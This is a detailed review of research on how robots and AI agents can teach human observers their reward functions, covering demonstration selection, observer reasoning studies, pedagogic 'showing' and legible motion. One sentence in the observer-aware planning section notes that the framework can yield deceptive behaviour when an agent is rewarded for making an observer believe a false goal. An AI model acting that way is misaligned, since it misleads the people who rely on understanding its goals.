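4. The robot gives a remedial demonstration of the missed inequality on a map that is as simple as possible, followed by a remedial test on a cluttered one.
5. If the observer fails that test too, further tests and corrections follow, without more demonstrations, until the observer gets one right.

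The missed inequality comes from the observer's mistake, so it may not belong to the lesson. For example, if an observer in a lesson about mud sends the robot on a long trip to recharge, the remedial demonstration would be about the value of recharging.

Two ideas from education research shaped this design. One is the zone of proximal development, which the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described as the range of tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. Lee and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean that examples should be neither too easy nor too hard for the learner's current understanding. The zone moves at a different speed for each person, so a teacher has to keep checking it. The algorithm approximates the zone by introducing inequalities one at a time and repeating those the observer missed.

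The other idea is the testing effect, the finding that people learn more if they spend some of their study time answering questions about the material. Lee and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Roediger and Karpicke. The testing effect is why the loop switches to tests alone after a second failure, even though another demonstration might seem more helpful at that point. Much of the research is about memory, but predicting a robot's path also requires planning, so the effect may not carry over fully.

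The remedial work ends once the observer answers correctly, even though someone with a mistaken belief can still predict the right path. An observer who overestimates the penalty for mud should fail the test of the penalty's upper limit in the same lesson, but a lucky guess on that test would leave the error uncorrected.

### The study of 2024

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people through Prolific and taught them in one of three ways. One group saw only demonstrations, in a sequence fixed in advance. A second also took diagnostic tests and saw corrections, and a third went through the full loop, which added remedial demonstrations and tests. Everyone learned about the delivery robot and a harder domain with a skateboard, then predicted the agent's path on six new maps in each domain.

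The full loop takes longer for people who make more mistakes, so Lee and colleagues matched the groups on the median number of interactions, counting each demonstration or test as one. The median was 11 in the delivery domain and 22 in the skateboard domain. They removed two people from the full-loop group, which left 68 people in each group. One passed every diagnostic test and so never saw remedial teaching. The other failed similar tests so many times that the researchers suspected inattention.

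| | Fixed lesson | Tests and feedback only | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Regret, skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Regret, both domains | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Guessed the sign of every weight, delivery | 34 of 66 | 37 of 68 | 40 of 68 |
| Guessed the sign of every weight, skateboard | 36 of 66 | 34 of 66 | 37 of 68 |

Regret was 43 per cent lower with the full loop than with the fixed lesson (p = 0.027). Lee's thesis rounds the averages less, and its figures give a reduction of 41 to 42 per cent. About six sevenths of the gain came from the skateboard domain, where the difference was significant on its own (p = 0.014). In the delivery domain, one needless step adds 0.21 to regret, and even the fixed-lesson group's regret was equivalent to only one such step per map, which left little room for improvement.

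The group that had only tests and feedback showed three quarters of the reduction in regret. That group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so we can't tell from the study how much of the reduction came from the tests and how much from the remedial teaching. In the delivery domain, remedial teaching seems to have added nothing. The evidence therefore supports the loop as a whole better than it supports choosing the next demonstration from the observer's answers.

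Lee and colleagues also scored the same predictions as right or wrong and found no significant differences, which makes the p-value of 0.027 for regret less convincing. It is also possible that the loop mostly made people's mistakes smaller without making them much rarer. For someone who has to know exactly which way a robot will turn, that would be a smaller benefit than the fall in regret suggests.

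Matching on the median leaves other differences between the groups. People who struggled in the full loop received more than 11 or 22 interactions, while people who struggled with the fixed lesson received no extra help. The two groups that took tests during the lesson also had more practice at drawing paths, which the final test required. Lee ran the full-loop condition first to find the median, so its participants were recruited in an earlier round than the rest.

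Participants did not notice the benefit. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent's strategy did not differ between the groups (p = 0.41), and neither did their ratings of how much each interaction had helped. One person in the full loop wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

In the skateboard domain, people who received only tests and feedback rated the teaching as less usable than people who received the fixed lesson (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5, p = 0.006). Several asked for more demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues suggest that learning of a gap in one's understanding is frustrating without help to close it. Lee's short summary describes the full loop as more usable than the baseline in one domain, but the published results do not show that.

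Participants' guesses about the signs of the agent's weights surprised Lee. They only had to decide whether the agent liked or disliked each feature, but even after the full loop more than 40 per cent got at least one sign wrong. Many of them must have predicted the agent's paths without working out its weights, although the method assumes that they infer weights.

Narayan later used the simpler version of the loop, with demonstrations, tests and corrections, as the starting point for a study of how people actually reason.

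### Questions chosen to find out what the observer believes

The tests in Lee's loop check whether a lesson has worked. Qian and colleagues instead ask questions before any teaching, to find out what the observer already believes. They considered asking people to describe their beliefs directly, but many did not understand the robot well enough to do so, and the descriptions were hard to translate into mathematics. So, like Lee, they ask people to predict what the robot will do in a given situation.

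The method starts with a list of policies that the observer might attribute to the robot and gives each a probability. It then selects the situation in which the observer's answer should narrow the list most. A situation where all the policies lead to the same action would reveal nothing. The method assumes that the observer picks one policy according to these probabilities and uses it throughout a quiz of several questions.

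After the quiz, it works out which policy best fits the answers and adjusts the probabilities. With the settings that Qian and colleagues used, the update simplifies to

new probability = (2 × old probability + 1) / 3

for the best-fitting policy, and two thirds of the old probability for each of the others. A policy at 25 per cent would rise to 50 per cent after one quiz. The method then shows the demonstrations that should most increase the observer's belief in the robot's true policy, and returns to questions. Qian and colleagues report that simulations and a controlled study with 30 people confirmed the value of personalising demonstrations in this way.

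### Letting the observer ask

Observers can also choose demonstrations themselves, since they may know better than any model what confuses them. But they do not always know what they have failed to notice. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) therefore combines the two approaches in a system called AI Teacher. It shows demonstrations chosen by an algorithm and lets the observer set up a situation and ask what the robot would do.

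AI Teacher models the observer as someone who knows which numbers appear in the reward function but not which feature each belongs to. This gives 24 to 32 candidate beliefs for each robot. The algorithm chooses the next example using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of examples and picks the first step of a promising one, rather than greedily picking the best next example.

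Qian and Unhelkar tested the idea with 24 people, who each learned about three simulated robots. A rescue robot dealt with a fire, debris and a patient in a fixed order. A navigation robot headed for the nearest odd-numbered door, and a recycling robot took items from a conveyor belt. Participants saw only demonstrations chosen by an algorithm for one robot, only demonstrations they requested for another, and a mixture for the third, in proportions they chose. The budget for each robot was 25 single actions, and each algorithm-chosen demonstration used five.

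Mixing requests with algorithm-chosen demonstrations produced higher average scores than algorithm-chosen demonstrations alone for all three robots, and about the same scores as requests alone. The largest reported gap was for the recycling robot, where people predicted 90 per cent of actions correctly with the mixture and 68 per cent without requests. But each average comes from only eight people, and the effect of the teaching method across all the robots was not significant (p = 0.17). The comparison also changed two things at once, because the group without requests saw examples chosen by Huang's algorithm instead of AI Teacher's.

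Of the 24 participants, 92 per cent rated their own requests as important for learning, and three quarters wanted both requested and teacher-chosen demonstrations, with control over the balance. One participant wrote that it would be easy to click through the teacher's examples without paying attention. Lee and colleagues suggest that their method could choose the teacher's demonstrations in a system that combines both kinds.

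People can also request demonstrations of situations that are missing from the robot's own model, which an algorithm selecting from that model would never choose. In a later experiment, Qian and Unhelkar (2024, *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*) taught 24 people about a real robot arm that sorts coloured blocks. Everyone could request demonstrations in a simulation, and half could also request them from the physical robot. One participant in that half put a shoe on the table to see what the robot would do, and another tried a green packet of chewing gum in place of a green block.

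Both groups predicted the robot's normal behaviour almost perfectly. In unexpected situations, the group with access to the physical robot scored 81 per cent and the other group 75 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Many participants may simply have guessed correctly that the robot would ignore objects it did not recognise.

### Teaching several observers at once

A robot that joins a rescue team may have to explain its decisions to several people quickly. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) extended Lee's particle filter to groups in which everyone sees the same demonstrations and takes the same tests. Because the demonstrations are shared, the robot has to choose whose expectations each one should contradict.

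They compared four targets for the robot's demonstrations: the member who knows least, the member who knows most, the team's common belief, and its joint belief. The common belief consists of the weights that every member still considers possible, and the joint belief consists of those that at least one member considers possible. To update the common belief, the filter multiplies the factors from all the members' answers. For the joint belief, it weights each particle by the factor from the member whose answer fits that particle best. If members give contradictory answers, there may be no common belief left, in which case the filter leaves out those who disagree with the majority.

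Jayaraman and colleagues simulated 300 teams of three learners, some quick and some slow, with learning rates estimated from participants in an earlier study by Lee. The robot moved on only when everyone had learned the current inequality. On average, it needed 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback to teach a team together, compared with 17.1 to teach the three members one after another. Teams ended with about the same average knowledge under both methods.

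Teaching the learners as a group saves the robot time. If the 17.1 rounds of individual teaching divide evenly, each learner sits through about 5.7 rounds alone but 7.7 in a group, because the quicker ones have to wait for the rest.

Overall, the robot's choice of which belief to target had no significant effect on the number of rounds or the final knowledge. But among teams whose members all learned at a similar speed, quick learners ended up knowing more when the robot targeted a team belief, and slow learners when it targeted an individual's belief. A robot would therefore need to find out how fast its audience learns to choose well which belief to target.

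These simulated learners never talked to one another, and they all updated their beliefs about the reward weights in the same way as the learners in the robot's model. A real team could include someone who just copies the last path they saw, and the simulation did not test how well the method would work for such a person.

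## A study of wrong demonstrations and of how observers reason

An observer who copies what the robot did before and one who works out what the robot values can make the same predictions for a long time. Both predict a detour on any map with a single patch of mud. They disagree only on a map where the detour takes four extra steps. The copier still expects a detour, while the other observer, who has worked out that mud is about as bad as three steps, expects the robot to walk straight through.

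Most methods for choosing demonstrations assume that the observer infers rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* describes the student in machine teaching as typically modeled with IRL, and the closed-loop method of Lee and colleagues makes the same assumption. Narayan collected some of the most direct evidence on this assumption in an experiment mainly about something else.

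### Correcting a wrong path

Narayan's study, dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026, borrows a technique from mathematics teaching in which the teacher shows a wrong solution and students explain and correct the error. Narayan cites a study by McLaren and colleagues of middle-school students learning decimals, some of whom think 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. Students who corrected such errors did better on a delayed test than students who only solved problems. Other studies found that students remember more when they explain their own reasoning, which researchers call self-explanation.

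In robot teaching, demonstrating a wrong path shows the observer a counterfactual trajectory. When the robot walks around mud in an ordinary demonstration, the observer has to imagine the route through the mud without help. If the lesson shows that route and labels it wrong, the observer only has to work out why it is wrong.

All participants learned about the delivery robot and the skateboard domain from the same fixed sequence of demonstrations, tests and corrections, which Narayan adapted from the simpler version of Lee's loop. Only the tests within the lesson differed:

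- The control group drew the path they expected the robot to take on a new map.
- The self-explanation group drew the path and explained their reasoning in a text box.
- The wrong-example group saw a wrong path, explained the error, then drew the correct path and explained that too.

Narayan took the wrong paths from the answers that Lee's participants had given to the same questions. If most of the wrong answers were the same path, Narayan used that path as the example. Otherwise, Narayan looked for different paths that earned the same reward and could come from the same false belief. For instance, two routes might cross the mud at different squares, but both would make sense only to someone who thinks mud is less bad than two steps. This method targets the most common mistake, so some participants probably had to correct an error they would never have made.

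Thirty-nine participants took the lesson and an immediate test, with 14 in the control group, 13 in the self-explanation group and 12 in the wrong-example group. Of these, 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later (12, 8 and 10 from the respective groups). The delay matters because the benefit of wrong examples in classrooms tends to appear later. The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses.

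| What Narayan expected of the wrong-example group | p |
|---|---|
| Most correct paths | 0.53 (immediate), 0.87 (delayed) |
| Lowest regret | 0.70 (immediate), 0.93 (delayed) |
| Best change in correct paths between the tests | 0.59 |
| Best change in regret between the tests | 0.23 |
| Highest ratings of how much the tests helped | 0.25 |
| Most mental effort | 0.35 |

According to the abstract, the findings nevertheless "suggest" better retention from wrong demonstrations and self-explanation. This claim is based on the average number of correct paths, which fell from the first test to the second in the control group and rose in the other two groups. But with p-values of 0.59 and 0.23, differences of this size would be common even if the test format had no effect.

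The trend is also poor evidence that wrong examples in particular help, because regret fell most in the self-explanation group, which never saw any, though only eight of its members took the second test. Better retention would normally mean forgetting less, but these groups improved overnight without further teaching, perhaps through practice on the first test or by chance.

The study was too small to show that the technique fails, either. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may have benefited little from the exercise.

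### How participants explained their predictions

The two groups that had to explain themselves wrote 363 explanations. Two coders sorted these into five types, and Narayan classified each of the 25 participants by the type they used most often.

| Type of explanation | Typical content | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Costs and benefits of features | 15 |
| Procedural | The task itself, such as reaching the destination | 4 |
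| Understanding | How confident or confused the participant feels | 3 |
| Imitation | An earlier demonstration or test | 2 |
| Other | | 1 |

One participant in the first row said that a detour to a charging station, shown as a green shape, was "not worth it" because of the extra distance. Another wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously," which counted as imitation. The two coders agreed on 78 per cent of the 72 explanations they both read. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63, a moderate level.

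Participants who mostly reasoned about rewards generally predicted better than the rest, on both tests and by both measures, although the single participant in the "other" category did better on some measures. Narayan concludes that the results support modelling observers as IRL learners.

These results do not show that reasoning about rewards caused the better predictions. Participants chose their own way of reasoning, and Narayan acknowledges that people who tend to reason about rewards may simply be better at this kind of task. Understanding the robot could also have led participants to write about its trade-offs, since those who hadn't understood it could only repeat the instructions, admit confusion or point to an earlier example. The size of the difference is uncertain because the imitation group had only two people and there is no reported significance test. A better experiment would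 randomly assign some people to work out how much each feature lowers the robot's reward and others to find the most similar earlier map.

Asking for an explanation may also have influenced how people reasoned, or at least what they wrote. A participant who drew a path because it looked familiar might still justify it by its advantages and disadvantages. The control group wrote no explanations, so the study has no record of how people reasoned when they weren't asked to explain.

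### Signs of copying in the earlier studies

In their 2021 studies, Lee and colleagues had only optional comments as evidence of how participants were learning. They found 47 relevant comments, which two coders sorted.

| | Reward inference | Imitation | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (two or three demonstrations per domain) | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| Second study (five demonstrations per domain) | 68% | 12% | 20% |

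Lee and colleagues suggest that people copy more when a task is unfamiliar and shift to inferring rewards after seeing more examples. They also point out that telling participants in the tutorials that each feature had a value may have encouraged them to infer rewards. The 47 comments came from only 27 of the 162 participants, so the percentages are weak evidence about the rest. Of the 15 people who left more than one comment, the coders agreed that eight kept to one way of learning and four switched, but they disagreed about the other three.

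The comments, which Lee reprints in his thesis, show how differently two observers can reason. One participant described the effort as "memorising the patterns of each level/stage". Another did by hand what an IRL algorithm does. This participant wrote an inequality for each of the five demonstrations in the delivery domain, assumed a penalty of 1 per step, and concluded that the penalty for entering a mud square is at least 3 and the reward for the delivery is at least 20. Both lower bounds are correct, since the true figures were 4 (3 for the mud and 1 for the step) and 26.

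Such precision was probably rare, since 46 per cent of the guesses at the reward weights that Lee collected in the 2024 experiment had at least one sign wrong. Random guessing would get all three signs right only one time in eight, so people had learned something about the weights. But Lee takes the result as further evidence that people do not carry out IRL the way an algorithm does.

In the skateboard domain, the scoring may have been too strict. Every move has a reward of −1, and riding the skateboard adds 0.825, so a move on the skateboard still has a net reward of −0.175. A participant who understood this might have given riding a negative weight, which would count as an error even though it leads to correct predictions. But the delivery domain doesn't have this problem, and answers there were wrong almost as often.

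A person can try to infer rewards and fail, so a wrong sign does not prove that they were imitating. Lee suspects that the skateboard domain pushed people towards imitation, because guesses improved with fuller teaching only in the delivery domain. With fewer than 70 people in each group, that difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

### Examples matched to the way people extrapolate

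If some people predict an agent's actions by copying its examples, the agent could choose examples that suit them. Lage and colleagues tested this in 2019 by creating one set of examples for each way of learning and comparing how well people predicted the agent's actions from each set.

The study used SCOT, adjusted to pick a fixed number of examples, for observers who infer rewards. For observers who imitate, it used a model that treats every situation as a point in a network, with stronger links between more similar situations. The learner knows the agent's action at a few points, and those actions spread along the links to the rest. The algorithm picks examples one at a time, each time adding the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

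The study had 147 participants, who each saw one set of examples from one domain and then predicted nine more of the agent's actions. In the HIV domain, the agent chose which of two drugs to give, if any, based on six blood measurements, which were drawn as bars. The other domain was a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
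| Correct, with examples chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Correct, with examples chosen for reward inference | 33% | 37% |
| p | below 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Correct by random guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Participants who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described reward inference | one person | 27% |

The difference between the domains makes sense, because an observer has to know what an action leads to in order to infer a reward from it. People can easily see where a step on a grid leads, but few can predict how a drug will change six blood measurements. Most participants in the HIV domain therefore looked for the most similar patient, and examples chosen to support that comparison helped them.

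In the grid domain, the 20 people who described reward inference got 66 per cent of the actions right, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described imitation. Narayan later found the same pattern, and the same doubt about cause applies. The examples designed for reward inference did not help even the people who used it, although a simulated reward learner had got every test question right with those examples and at most 22 per cent right with the others.

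The case for matching examples to observers therefore depends on the HIV result, which has another possible explanation. The examples for imitators were 12 separate situations, while those for reward learners were sequences of three consecutive situations, which probably resembled one another. Greater variety might have helped any observer. Lage and colleagues also tested only one set of each type per domain.

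People also differed in what they considered similar. In the HIV domain, some compared the heights of the bars and others the overall shape of the graph. In the grid domain, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only colour mattered. Choosing good examples for a copier requires knowing which situations look alike to that person.

### The smallest set of examples for a learner that copies

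If the features that the learner compares are known, the problem has an exact solution. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, study a learner that copies by scoring each action. Behaviour cloning is a form of imitation learning in which the learner acquires a direct rule from situations to actions. Their learner gives action a in state s the score w · φ(s, a) and picks the action with the highest score. When it sees the teacher choose a, it keeps only the weights for which

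w · (φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b

This resembles the inequality in IRL, except that φ describes only the action itself, while the features in IRL are totals over everything that follows an action. The learner therefore doesn't have to plan or know where an action leads.

Bharti and colleagues illustrate this with a game. A board has six slots, and each is either empty or holds one of four types of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, and the one furthest to the right if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the rule to a learner whose features are the slot number and the number of edges:

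- On one board, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the teacher picks the one on the right. This shows that w_slot > 0.
- On the other, the teacher picks a diamond in slot 1 over one in slot 6 that has one edge fewer. This shows that w_edges > 5·w_slot.

No diamond can be more than five slots to the right of another, so under these weights a single extra edge always outweighs position. One board could not teach both inequalities, because the first requires a tied diamond to the left of the chosen one, and the second requires the chosen diamond to be in slot 1, where nothing can be to its left.

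To find such sets, the algorithm deletes redundant inequalities and then looks for the fewest states that produce the rest, much as SCOT does with trajectories. Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Greedy choice needs at most about 1 + ln(A − 1) times the minimum, where A is the number of actions. (They leave out the 1, but without it the limit for two actions would be zero.)

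A copier and a reward learner can need very different demonstrations. Suppose a copier notices only whether there is mud ahead and which way the goal lies. When the robot detours around one patch, the copier learns to turn aside at mud. When the robot takes the direct route on the two-patch map, the situation looks the same to the copier but the robot does the opposite, so no weights on these two features can fit both demonstrations. A reward learner can use the same pair to set a lower and an upper limit on the penalty for mud. A participant in 2021 seems to have had the copier's difficulty with the squares that stood for mud, writing, "It seems they should be avoided, but not always." The coders classed the comment as imitation.

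A copier would need demonstrations that draw attention to the length of the detour, for example on two maps that differ only in that length. However, the agent could teach a copier any rule that fits the learner's features, even one that is not optimal for any simple reward function. Bharti and colleagues tested their algorithm only on artificial problems, so it is unknown how well its examples would teach people.

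### Watching an agent that is still learning

People read more into behaviour than reward inference and imitation cover. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked observers what they inferred from videos of agents still learning their tasks. They first interviewed nine people, who watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake. Then 34 others watched a cleaning robot and a robot arm pushing a box of medicine, at early, middle and late stages of learning. The second group gave 816 answers containing 1,105 separate statements.

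The statements concerned four themes: the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. Some observers thought that a robot moved at random, others that it repeated what had worked before, and others that it planned for a result. Observers also credited agents with goals that were not in the reward function. One interviewee, for example, thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". An observer who adds a goal like this is considering reward functions that the methods for choosing demonstrations leave out.

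Observers often attributed the agent's early behaviour to a lack of knowledge, but almost never did so by the last videos. IRL, by contrast, attributes every choice to the agent's rewards.

The study is limited as evidence about how people reason unprompted, because Hilpert and colleagues asked participants about each of the four themes directly. A single investigator did most of the coding, and they did not test whether any of these inferences helped people predict the agent. Their participants also knew that the agents were learning, whereas the methods for choosing demonstrations assume that the observer regards the robot as an expert. If the owner of a new delivery robot thinks it is still learning, the owner may take its detour around the mud for a mistake and learn nothing about the penalty for mud.

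## Changing the behaviour itself to make it more informative

The delivery robot in the earlier examples always takes its best route. To inform an observer, it picks a map on which that route is revealing, just as Huang's car picked traffic situations. It could also take a route it would not normally take. If some squares are painted blue and the paint makes no difference to the robot, an observer may still wonder whether it avoids them. A robot whose only goal is to deliver its package might never cross a blue square, but one that also aims to help the observer understand it could go out of its way to cross several. Narayan's lessons also included paths the robot would not take, but labelled them as wrong, whereas here the robot presents the unusual path as its own behaviour.

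People do the same when they teach. A cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken may wash their hands more conspicuously than usual, so that the beginner notices that raw meat must not touch other food. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) call this showing a task, as opposed to just doing it.

### A demonstrator who anticipates the observer

Their model has three layers. The first describes someone who is only doing the task and sometimes makes mistakes:

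P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ e^(Q(s, a)/λ)

Q(s, a) is the most reward the demonstrator can still earn after taking action a in state s, and a larger λ means more mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives P_doing(ξ | R), the probability of the whole path. The second layer is an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task and applies Bayes' rule:

P_observing(R | ξ) ∝ P_doing(ξ | R) · P(R)

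The third is a demonstrator who knows how this observer reasons and favours the paths that would lead to the right conclusion:

P_showing(ξ | R) ∝ P_observing(R | ξ)^α

When α is zero, the demonstrator picks a path at random. The larger α is, the more often they pick the most convincing one. A good example has to be consistent with the right answer and count against the alternatives. Ho and colleagues compare two sets of examples for teaching even numbers, (2, 2, 2) and (2, 18, 202). Both sets contain only even numbers, but a beginner who sees the first may think that "even" means "two".

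### Two goals and four paths

The paper's appendix applies the model to a grid three squares wide and two high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is one of the top corners, X on the left or Y on the right. Each goal can be reached by an inner path, through the top middle square, or an outer path, through the bottom corner below the goal. All four paths take two steps.

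The probabilities below are invented, because the appendix uses inequalities instead of specific values. The observer expects the agent to make a best move nine times in ten and to choose at random among the other moves the rest of the time. If two moves tie for best, the observer expects each with equal probability. Before the first step, X and Y are equally likely.

| Path | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Belief in X after one step | Belief in X at the end |
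|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer path to X | 40.5% | 1% | 82% | 97.6% |
| Inner path to X | 40.5% | 2.25% | 50% | 94.7% |
| Inner path to Y | 2.25% | 40.5% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Outer path to Y | 1% | 40.5% | 18% | 2.4% |

Someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either path. But a person heading for Y could take the inner path to X by making one mistake, at the last step, whereas taking the outer path would require two. The outer path is therefore better evidence for X, so a demonstrator who is showing the goal prefers it. This preference is slight with α = 1, at 49 per cent against 47, and grows to 64 per cent against 36 with α = 20.

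Ho and colleagues state that the same order holds when the observer expects mistakes to follow the formula for P_doing, but the order can reverse. Suppose reaching the right goal earns a reward of 1, reaching the wrong one ends the task with no reward, the discount factor is 0.99 and λ is 0.5. The observer's belief that X is the goal is then 81 per cent after the outer path and 88 per cent after the inner one. Under this formula, a wrong first step reduces the reward only slightly, so the first step reveals little, whereas choosing X when Y is just as close is strong evidence for X.

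### People who were asked to show a task

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues told half of them to reach a given goal and the other half to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the model predicted which way of approaching the goal would reveal it more clearly. People showing a partner the goal chose that approach in about 61 per cent of trials, compared with 35 per cent for people told only to reach it (p < 0.001).

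The second experiment, with 58 people, was about reward functions. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each tile colour (orange, purple or cyan) was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it visited a greater variety of safe colours and often went back and forth over them, returning to an earlier square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80), but this task did not penalise extra steps, whereas the delivery robot would incur a penalty for each one.

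A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that demonstrators are only doing the task, recovered the values of the tiles more accurately from the paths meant to show those values. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) tested whether people also learn more from such paths in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. They gave the 464 paths from this experiment to new participants, who each watched one path and judged which colours were safe. Ho and colleagues told half of the observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them.

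| | Odds of a correct judgement | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a path meant to show the task | 1.5 times higher | 3.3 points higher |
| Hearing that the demonstrator was trying to teach | 1.14 times higher | 3.6 points higher |

Ho and colleagues describe the figures in the first column as increases in accuracy, but their statistical method measures odds. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, the figures correspond to an accuracy of about 86 per cent with showing and 82 per cent with being told that they were being taught. Observers therefore did learn more from showing. Being told helped them much less, although it raised their confidence by at least as much.

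In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) checked that people showing a task aren't simply acting more randomly than people just doing it. They fitted two models to each participant's behaviour, an ordinary planning model and one that took the observer's beliefs into account. The second model explained the behaviour of people showing the task far better than the first, but it was not significantly better for people just doing the task (p = 0.15).

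### Movements that reveal their goal early

In the two-goal grid, the outer path raises the belief in X to 82 per cent after one step, while the inner path leaves it at 50. This matters to someone who works beside a robot arm and has to know which object it is reaching for before it gets there. Roboticists call a movement legible if an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score it as

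legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and f(t) is a weight, such as the time remaining, that is larger at earlier moments. If we count the start and each step in the grid example, the outer path scores about 0.61 and the inner path 0.50.

An arm reaching for the right-hand of two objects can raise this score by swinging further right than it needs to. This makes the movement less predictable, because an observer who already knew the goal would expect a direct reach. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online for separate tests of legibility and predictability. In the legibility test, people watched a point, a robot or a human arm move and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Early correct answers scored highest and wrong answers scored zero. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (p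 = 0.019), a small effect.

### Explanation as a planning problem

The first model of showing has no term for what a path costs. It only limits how long and how unlikely a path may be. In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues therefore gave the demonstrator a reward that combines the task with the effect on the observer:

reward for showing = task reward + κ · (belief in the truth after the step − belief before it)

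The constant κ sets how much the demonstrator values being understood. If two extra steps lower the delivery robot's score by 2 points but raise the observer's belief in its true weights from 50 to 80 per cent, they are worth taking when κ is above 6.7.

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, generalised this idea. Their observer-aware Markov decision process extends an ordinary one with a model of what the observer believes after each sequence of actions and a reward that depends on that belief. In one example, a robot has to stack lettered blocks to spell ARMS, but an observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The most efficient plan starts with a move that suits both words. A robot rewarded for being understood first puts the R on the A, which would be a setback for RAMS. The framework can also produce deceptive behaviour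 if the agent is rewarded when the observer believes in a false goal.

Such problems are hard because the best action depends on everything the observer has seen so far. Miura and Zilberstein proved that they are PSPACE-complete, which means that no fast general method for solving them is known. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024), the planner reduces computation by rounding the observer's beliefs to points on a regular grid.

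The policy summarisation method that Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein proposed in 2025 applies this framework to the explanation of a reward function. They call it an explainer MDP. The agent still moves through its usual environment, but its reward for taking action a in state s is

R_E = P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, R) over the observer's beliefs

R* is the true reward function, and the average runs over sampled reward functions that the observer might have in mind. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the factor by which the action multiplies the observer's belief in R*. An action scores highly if the true reward function makes it much more likely than the observer expected.

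This can lead the agent away from its usual behaviour. Suppose its best action has a probability of 80 per cent under R* and 60 per cent on average under the observer's beliefs, which gives it a score of 1.3. Another action, which the agent would seldom choose, has probabilities of 15 and 5 per cent and scores 3. Because the formula has no separate term for the task, the explainer prefers the second action unless it leads to less informative actions later.

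The method also adds these factors up over time, although successive pieces of evidence multiply a belief. Before discounting, two actions that each double the belief score a total of 4. An action that quadruples the belief and another that leaves it unchanged score a total of 5, although the observer ends up with the same belief. Adding the logarithms of the factors would remove this difference.

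Choudhury and colleagues give the method a limited evaluation, on a small grid with three goals of different value. A simulated Bayesian observer estimated the rewards more accurately after watching behaviour produced by the method than after watching ordinary expert behaviour. They report, without giving figures, that the observer's policy also lost less reward. They leave a comparison with machine teaching and a study with people to future work.

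### When the observer takes a lesson literally

An observer who assumes that every path is optimal has no reason to rule out an agent's true weights as long as the agent takes its best route. An agent that alters its behaviour can mislead this observer. On the two-patch map, for example, the delivery robot might stress its dislike of mud by taking the detour, which is four steps longer than its usual route through the mud. The observer would conclude that mud is at least as bad as four extra steps, and so rule out the true value of three. An observer who copies the behaviour it sees would learn to expect the detour, and one who copied Ho's participants would expect the agent to walk in circles.

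An observer who knows that the path is a lesson can avoid this error and may draw a stronger conclusion than a literal observer. But someone who mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson can go wrong in the opposite direction. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared these mistakes for the case where a person demonstrates and a robot learns. In their example, the robot wants to know whether it may walk on grass, and it already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed, a person going about their business takes either route equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. With even odds at the start, the robot's belief that grass is allowed becomes:

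| The robot assumes that the person is | After a walk on the grass | After a walk on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Acting normally | 100% | 33% |
| Teaching | 100% | 0% |

If a robot assumes the person is teaching when they are acting normally, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, although there is still a one in three chance that it is allowed. The opposite mistake, treating the walk as normal behaviour when the person is teaching, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

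Milli and Dragan proved that the first mismatch is never better than the second in any task where both sides share the same payoff. The proof compares four pairs, from best to worst:

1. A teacher with a learner who expects teaching.
2. A teacher with a literal learner.
3. An ordinary demonstrator with a literal learner.
4. An ordinary demonstrator with a learner who expects teaching.

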